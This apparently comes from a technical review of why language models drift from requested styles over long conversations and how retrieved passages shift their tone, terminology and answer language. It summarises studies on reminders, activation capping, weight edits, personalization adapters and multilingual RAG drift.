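For sad speech, D was 65.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 26.7 for GPT-4o and 21.3 for Gemini Live. The emotion detector's ratings matched those of human listeners only moderately, but the same detector scored every turn, so its errors probably don't explain such large falls. The wording drifted as well as the voice, with transcripts of supposedly sad replies also becoming less sad.

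When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to restate the style before each later reply, it correctly answered every time that it should speak sadly, yet its sad speech still declined by an average of 30.3 points. A model can evidently retrieve an instruction when asked about it but give it too little weight when writing about something else.

### When the instruction is cut off

An instruction can also disappear completely. When a conversation outgrows the context window (the most text the model can read at once), some systems discard the oldest text first, including any instructions in it.

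Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, tested this with Llama 3 8B and an 8,192-token context window. They told the model to be deeply pessimistic and mixed small talk with questions that called for long answers. The model kept the style well until about turn 36, when the instruction left the window and adherence fell to zero.

The simple fix for this failure is to keep the instruction and discard the oldest parts of the conversation instead. The failure can't explain the drift that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found, because their longest conversations, at up to 110,000 tokens, fitted inside the models' context windows. A sudden change of style suggests a missing instruction, while a gradual one probably has another cause.

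### Copying recent text

A model continues from its own output, so one pompous sentence makes another more likely, just as each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely. Other text in the context, including any retrieved passages, can also influence the style. The Llama 2 model that adopted the other speaker's instruction was presumably copying from its context.

Copying can also keep a style steady. If the first ten pages of the badger story are plain, the model has ten pages of plain prose to imitate. Copying alone therefore doesn't explain the first slip, though it may explain why the story doesn't recover. To test this directly, researchers could rewrite a model's earlier replies in the right style and check whether its later replies improve.

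### The default voice

Post-training gives an assistant a default style, and the model may return to it when nothing in the context is strong enough to keep it in another. In tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the answers models gave in character became more like those the same models gave with no character assigned. Lin and colleagues found that speech models were best at keeping to happy or neutral speech and a North American accent, which were mostly their defaults.

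Milička and colleagues found that, in written English, most models on average made their continuations more informational than the human originals. Base models often stayed closer to the human style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect, so although it can break a repetition loop, it may have little effect on style.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default voice inside three open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and while it answered normally. The difference between the average activity in the two cases is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model far enough away from the assistant end often made it write in mystical, theatrical prose.

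They then followed conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or edited text, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In *Persistent Personas?*, models moved towards the default instead, but both studies fit the idea that a model adopts the voice that suits recent messages. An assistant's voice suits a request for a recipe, so a model playing a vampire loses its persona, while a distressed user may draw an ordinary assistant out of its usual role.

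Lu and colleagues found some direct support for this. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a reply depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before, although the conversation partly shapes that message. The axis also measures character more than sentence length or formality, so these results are indirect evidence about the badger.

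### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a certain level and doesn't keep getting worse, as it would if each slip caused a bigger one. In one test, they told models to rewrite a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user made conflicting requests, such as asking for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. In a second test, models played shop or airline customers with fixed goals.

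They measured drift as the KL divergence between each model and GPT-4.1, which is zero when both assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as they differ. They then fitted a line to the changes from turn to turn:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

Here D_t is the divergence at turn t, and the line predicts no change at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the line predicts no change at a divergence of 20.4. It predicts a fall of 6.6 from a divergence of 25 and a rise of 7.7 from 15.

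Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back, but the slope is weak evidence for one. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the slope would be close to −1, as most of theirs are. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which would make the swings larger at every turn instead of letting them settle.

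The simpler finding, that divergence didn't keep growing over the turns tested, is more convincing. It is compatible with the longer decline in *Persistent Personas?*, because a model that drifts towards its default voice can drift little further once it reaches it. However, distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't measure style alone, and in the rewriting task the user was asking for the changes that the original instruction ruled out.

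### Reminders and their cost

The easiest remedy is to repeat the instruction. In simulated customer conversations by Dongre and colleagues, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model, and raised an LLM judge's scores by 16% to 27%. The judge assessed progress towards the customer's goal as well as communication style. Reminders didn't help on every measure, and the fitted level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

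Asking the model to restate the instruction can also help. In the speech tests, this cut GPT-4o mini's drift from 65.3 to 30.3 points for sadness and from 49.7 to 14.9 for an Indian accent. It did little for Step-Audio 2 mini, which often recalled the instruction incorrectly.

When Xu and Sheng repeated their instruction at every turn, the style held, but the copies used 40% of the context window. The window filled up at turn 23 instead of turn 36, so the system would have to start discarding the conversation sooner. Occasional reminders should take up far less space, and this matters less in a window of a million tokens.

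Li and colleagues compared repeating the instruction with two other ways of strengthening it. One of these, classifier-free guidance, computes the next token's probabilities with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, much as context-aware decoding does with a retrieved passage. It worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones.

The paper's own method, split-softmax, increases the model's attention to the instruction. If the instruction's share of attention is π, the method raises it to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Early in a conversation, this worked better than repeating the instruction, but it worked worse in later turns. The early improvement suggests that attention affects drift, although extra attention to an instruction might help even if drift has another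 cause. Applying any of the three methods more strongly lowered scores on a general knowledge test.

### Editing activations and weights

Developers can also change the model's internal activity directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

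Lu and colleagues used a gentler version called activation capping. It changes the model's activity only when that activity leaves its normal range on the Assistant Axis, moving it back to the edge of the range. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. But capping holds a model to its default character, so it would probably interfere when a user wants the model to play a vampire.

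Xu and Sheng made a permanent edit to the weights. They ran 10,000 requests with and without a style instruction and averaged the difference in the model's activity to get a style direction r. Then they changed the matrices W that write into the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

This multiplies the part of each output that lies along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit uses no context tokens, and in the long-conversation test it kept the pessimistic style in more than 98% of replies. The next table shows averages over eight styles from separate tests of Llama 3 8B, judged by GPT-4.

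| Method | Quality, out of 10 | Replies in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| No style control | 7.89 | 0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Training on preferred answers | 7.71 | 82% |
| Weight edit | 7.13 | 95% |
| Weight edit, then training | 7.95 | 96% |

On these averages, the instruction is slightly more consistent than the edit, although Xu and Sheng describe the edit as much more consistent. The edit does better in long conversations, but with lower quality unless further training follows. It also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 3.4 points in each of two models. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes a model slightly more likely to state unverified things with confidence, which would make it a poor choice for anyone worried about hallucination.

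The method handles broad styles, such as poetic, concise or French, but gave inconsistent results for the style of a botanist who specializes in subtropical orchids. The strength of an edit also needs tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that early versions of one model became incoherent when steered at a strength of 0.5, so its experiments used 0.2 for them.

Some side effects don't show up in ordinary capability tests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined one technique in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. It adds a persona vector during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model doesn't learn the unwanted trait. The technique had preserved general knowledge in earlier checks, but Tang and Murillo's team found that it changed which requests the models refused. Developers who edit a model to keep its tone steady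 should therefore retest its safety as well as its style.

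## What retrieved text does to style, tone and language

A model tends to imitate its context, so retrieved passages could help it keep a style or pull it away from one. Developers rely on this imitation when they want a model to write like a particular person. It can also change the style unintentionally, as when a chatbot answers a worried patient in the wording of a clinical guideline.

### Retrieving a person's own writing

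Suppose someone who has written 200 product reviews wants help reviewing a kettle. The system finds the few old reviews most relevant to the new one and puts them in the prompt, with an instruction to follow their patterns.

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests of this method for short texts such as headlines and email subject lines. The tests use ROUGE-1, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words the output shares with what the person actually wrote. For subject lines, a small model trained for the task scored 0.379 with no example, 0.473 with an example from a random user, 0.486 with a random example by the same person, and 0.586 with that person's most relevant example. A random example by the same person was therefore barely better than one by a stranger. Most of the gain seems to have come from seeing the format and a similar subject, which have little to do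 with personal style.

*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to whole emails, research abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts. With retrieved examples, Llama 2 7B's ROUGE-1 score nearly doubled for emails, from 0.177 to 0.349, but rose only from 0.277 to 0.287 for reviews. One possible reason is that people reuse greetings, signatures and stock phrases in emails, and a model can copy these.

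Shared words are a poor measure of style, so Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, used programs trained to recognise authors. They gave models a summary of a real text, with either five random samples of its author's writing or none. The table shows how often that author was among the program's five best guesses, out of 50 to 150 authors, for text written by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

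| Kind of text | No samples | Five samples | The author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The samples clearly helped, but imitations of blogs and forum posts were still much harder to recognise than real ones. The program also recognises subjects, and journalists tend to cover different topics, which is probably why it did so well on news articles written without samples. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

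Choosing samples by topic, as most retrieval systems do, made the imitations harder to recognise. For emails, the average recognition rate across three models fell from 69% with random samples to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show less of an author's range. But a separate measure based on countable features of style hardly changed (72% against 70%), so the drop may not mainly reflect a loss of style.

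Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) found a small benefit from choosing relevant samples in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*. They tested three recent models on abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts. An LLM judge compared each output with what the person had written and rated its style from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 2.25 with no samples, 2.35 with four random samples and 2.46 with the four most relevant. Because the judge saw the person's text, the ratings may reflect similar content as well as similar style.

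Retrieved samples therefore move a model towards a person's style, though not very far. The real texts in the tasks used by Patel and colleagues average about 140 to 300 tokens, so these results can't show whether samples would have kept the badger story plain for ten pages.

### Five passages against a trained adapter

You can also give a model someone's style by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on their writing while the model's original weights stay fixed. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared this with retrieval on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

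The style test used 50 authors who had each posted at least 50 short stories online. Deng held back five stories per author and measured the probability the model assigned to the last 100 characters of each. For retrieval, the context included five passages from the author's other stories.

The results are in nats per token. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. Retrieval gained 0.060 nats per token over using no history, which makes a typical token about 6% more probable. The adapter gained 0.473 nats per token, which makes it about 60% more probable. These gains multiply across tokens, so an ending of 22 tokens, the typical length here, becomes nearly 4 times as probable with retrieval and about 33,000 times as probable with the adapter.

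Better search would hardly have helped, because putting the author's full history in the context gained only 0.076 nats.

A second test measured whether each method knew what a person had and hadn't mentioned. It used 50 invented people, with six questions each about facts in their histories and six about plausible facts that were absent. (The paper describes the two tests as covering the same 50 users, but one used real fiction authors and the other these invented people.)

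| Method | Style gain, nats per token | Absent facts recognised | Present facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0 | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| Retrieval | 0.060 | 99.0% | 35.3% |
| Adapter | 0.473 | 8.7% | 56.3% or 73.7% |
| Adapter told to decline if unsure | not tested | 53.3% | 42.0% or 70.7% |

The paper gives two different figures for the adapter's recall of present facts, one with the instruction to decline and one without. Both are higher than the figure for retrieval.

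Retrieval's 99.0% on absent facts is less impressive than it looks, because a system that always answered "no" would score 100%. The retrieval prompt told the model to answer "no, we have not discussed that" if the passages weren't relevant, and the model evidently did this too often, since it recalled only about a third of the facts that were present. A similar instruction raised the adapter's score from 8.7% to 53.3%, so the prompt accounts for about half of the 90-point gap.

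The style result is more fragile. When Deng repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter's lead over retrieval fell from 0.413 nats to 0.003, while its disadvantage on absent facts grew to 79 points with the instruction in place. Deng suggests that Llama's heavier post-training makes its style harder to shift, but notes that the models also differ in other ways.

Even on Qwen, some of the gain may reflect the conventions of online fiction more than any one author's voice. Deng did not test an adapter trained on other people's stories, which would show how much. Readers may also notice less difference than the probabilities suggest. In 750 blind comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the adapter's continuation about 60% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Premier chose the one written with retrieval slightly more often.

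This is reasonable evidence that retrieved samples have a weak effect on the style of one small model, but not that adapters work better in general. Larger models may be better at learning from samples.

### Tone that comes with the source

By contrast, Kang and McCosker (2026) argue in *TA-RAG* that retrieved documents strongly affect style, often in unwelcome ways. Clinical protocols, policies and textbooks have their own terms, reading level and tone, and a model that draws on them for facts may copy these too.

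In their examples, a clinical guideline may use the term "HIV patient", while support groups prefer "person living with HIV". An advanced textbook may lead an AI tutor to give a beginner an explanation that only an expert could follow. A chatbot that retrieves a mental health guideline may answer a distressed person correctly but coldly. Legal sources could plausibly have the same effect, for instance if a tenant asks about a deposit and gets an answer full of "the lessee" and "hereinafter".

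Faithfulness scores would not reflect any of this, because an answer that copies "HIV patient" from a guideline is faithful to it. Rewording the term might even lower the score if the checker penalizes changes in wording.

Kang and McCosker's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They argue that the retrieved text sets the style before the model processes any instruction about tone, so that later instructions come too late. This seems too strong, because many systems put their instructions first, and in any system the model processes the whole prompt before it writes a word. Both the documents and the instruction can influence the style, and which has more influence needs to be tested.

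Deng's result gives some reason to doubt that retrieved documents usually determine a model's style. If an author's full history barely changes how a model writes, a few pages of clinical prose might not change it much either. But a term like "HIV patient" is far easier to pick up than a novelist's voice, and the copying measured by Godbole and colleagues shows that a model can reuse a source's wording even if it doesn't adopt the source's overall style.

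Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same facts in either clinical or plain language, with the same question and the same instruction about tone. They could then compare the reading level and terminology of its answers.

### Answers in the wrong language

Researchers have run this kind of test for language, which is much easier to measure than tone. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and used GPT-4o to translate the questions, answers, instructions and supporting passages into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. People checked the translations. This let the researchers change the language of the passages while keeping everything else in one language.

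Every prompt told the model which language to answer in, and the main tests also included four worked examples in that language. When Llama 3 8B was told to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset in Chinese, 92.0% of its responses were in Chinese if the passages were also in Chinese. This fell to 79.5% with Russian passages, 77.7% with Arabic ones and 68.4% with English ones. The passages had the same content in each language, so this is good evidence that their language caused the drift.

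English passages were the most disruptive, and when models drifted into the wrong language, it was usually English, even when no passage was in English. On another dataset, when Llama had to answer in Russian from Chinese passages, more than 90% of its wrong-language responses were in English. Copying from the passages can't explain this. Foreign passages seem to make the model less likely to stay in the intended language, and it then returns to the language that dominates its training text, much as a model playing a character may return to its default assistant voice. In one exception, when the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered in Arabic from Russian passages, only 24% of its wrong-language responses on one dataset were in English.

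The worked examples improved the answers but increased language drift, even though the examples were in the right language. For answers meant to be in Russian, they raised the average word-overlap score from 0.193 to 0.373 but lowered the share of responses in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the drift partly to longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to switch languages. They found that the model often switched partway through, after writing the first steps in the right language.

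They conclude that the models understood the questions but failed to answer in the expected language. When they translated answers in other languages into Chinese, the overlap score for questions with English passages rose from 0.182 to 0.263, so some of those answers had been correct. However, GPT-4o rated only 55% of the responses in this condition as matching the correct answer in meaning, so the models also often got the answer itself wrong.

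Many of the drifted responses may also have had only minor problems. In 55% to 74% of them, the main problem was the form of a name, such as a different spelling or transliteration. HotpotQA answers are often just names, and many Chinese readers would probably accept a film title in English.

### Steering the model back to the right language

The remedy proposed by Li and colleagues adjusts the logit z of each possible next token:

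$$z' = \begin{cases} \alpha z & \text{if the token belongs to the intended language} \\ z & \text{if it is neutral, such as a digit or comma} \\ \beta z & \text{if it belongs to another language} \end{cases}$$

They set α to 1.1 and β to 0.9, and start the adjustment after the first few tokens. Suppose the only two candidates are a Chinese token with a logit of 10 and an English one with a logit of 11. The adjustment changes the logits to 11 and 9.9, which raises the Chinese token's probability from 27% to 75%.

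The table compares this soft penalty with an instruction alone and with a ban on tokens from other languages. All results are for Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA with English passages.

| Answers in | Right language, instruction only | Right language, soft penalty | Overlap score, instruction only | Overlap score, ban | Overlap score, soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 68.4% | 90.6% | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.306 |
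| Arabic | 85.4% | 96.4% | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 80.2% | 95.4% | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.422 |

The soft penalty improved the answers as well as their language. For Chinese, it scored 0.306, compared with 0.263 for the original answers after translation, so the gain isn't only from matching the language of the answer key. The ban did worse than the instruction for Chinese but about the same for the other two languages. It also shortened the model's reasoning, from 104 tokens to 39 for Chinese, perhaps because the model couldn't write needed names and terms.

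Like the multiplicative repetition penalty, the formula has the reverse effect on negative logits. Subtracting 20 from both logits in the example would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but the formula would then turn −10 and −9 into −11 and −8.1. The Chinese token's probability would fall from 27% to 5%, when the method is meant to raise it. The method presumably worked in these tests because the leading tokens usually had positive logits, and a developer using another model would need to check that this holds.

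The method also requires identifying which language each token belongs to. This is easy for Chinese, Arabic and Russian, which are written in different scripts from English, but much harder for Portuguese, which shares most of its letters and many word pieces with English.

Both models in the study are small and old, and newer ones may well drift less. The study is still the clearest evidence that retrieved text can make a model depart from what its user asked for. It supports Kang and McCosker's argument only indirectly, because a change of language is much more abrupt than a change of tone.

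### Separating facts from style

If retrieved documents bring an unwanted tone, one solution is to keep their prose away from the model that writes the answer. Suppose a children's guide to a lighthouse draws on a leaflet that reads, "Opened in 1817, the aforementioned edifice attains a height of 27 metres." The first step extracts two facts, the opening year and the height. In the second step, the model receives only those facts and writes, "The lighthouse opened in 1817. It is 27 metres tall."

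*Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) describes a system that works this way, but to avoid exposing private documents. A helper model extracts only the facts relevant to the question, and the main model answers from those. According to the paper, this often discards the style, structure and tone of the original passages, which it treats as a drawback. As an optional fix, the system can rewrite the facts as a passage in the documents' usual tone, using a few examples as templates. For the lighthouse guide, the loss would be an advantage, and the rewriting step could use examples of children's writing instead.

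Rewriting retrieved passages can change how a model uses them. *Align Documents to Questions* (2026) tested models that received a correct retrieved document alongside an incorrect one written by a language model. On one set of questions, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 19.4% with the original documents to 77.4% after a rewriting step adapted the correct documents to the question. The paper attributes the change to models' bias toward the style of generated text. Rewriting may also have made the answer easier to find. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how rewriting affects the tone of the answer.

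Other designs try to separate style from content. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) prompts a model to describe a writer's tone, vocabulary and sentence structure without mentioning what the writing samples are about. *Who are you?* (2026) supplies a style profile, past messages and biographical facts as separate inputs, and forbids the model to invent further facts about the person.

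Patel and colleagues tested how well such a description can replace the samples. Their system fills in a profile of 28 aspects of a writer's style, such as sentence length, hedging and ways of closing an argument, and supports it with quotations. One version then writes from the profile alone. Another drafts from the samples, then uses the profile to revise the draft twice.

| Method | Average style rating, out of 5 |
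|---|---|
| Retrieved samples, standard prompt | 2.46 |
| Samples, with a request to work out the style first | 2.64 |
| Profile without samples | 2.66 |
| Samples, then revision using the profile | 2.67 |

The profile alone matched the full method on judged style, although its texts shared fewer words with the real ones in all 27 comparisons. This is encouraging for designs that separate style from content, because a description seems to convey much of what the samples do. But the profile still quotes the samples, so the separation isn't complete. The second row is perhaps the most useful for developers, because adding one request to the prompt achieved nearly as much as the profile and both revisions.

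A third option is to store the style in the model's weights and supply the content in the prompt. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) trains an adapter on authors' writing, then gives it a summary of what to write about. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) has a similar purpose and pairs plain descriptions of passages' content with the passages themselves, so the model learns to write a passage from its description. Deng's results are a reason for caution, since an adapter trained on a person's history also made up facts about them.

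Each of these tests covers part of the problem, but none combines facts from a document in one style with an answer in another. A fair test would compare a two-step system with ordinary RAG under the same tone instruction and measure accuracy as well as tone, because the extraction step can introduce mistakes. For example, if a guideline recommends a drug "only in adults without kidney disease" and the extraction step keeps only the recommendation, the final answer may be friendly and readable but dangerous for patients the guideline excludes.

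Some wording also can't be changed without changing the content. Replacing "material breach" with "a big problem" loses the term's legal meaning, whereas "person living with HIV" can safely replace "HIV patient". A system that rewrites for tone should therefore check its final answer against the original passage as well as the extracted facts.
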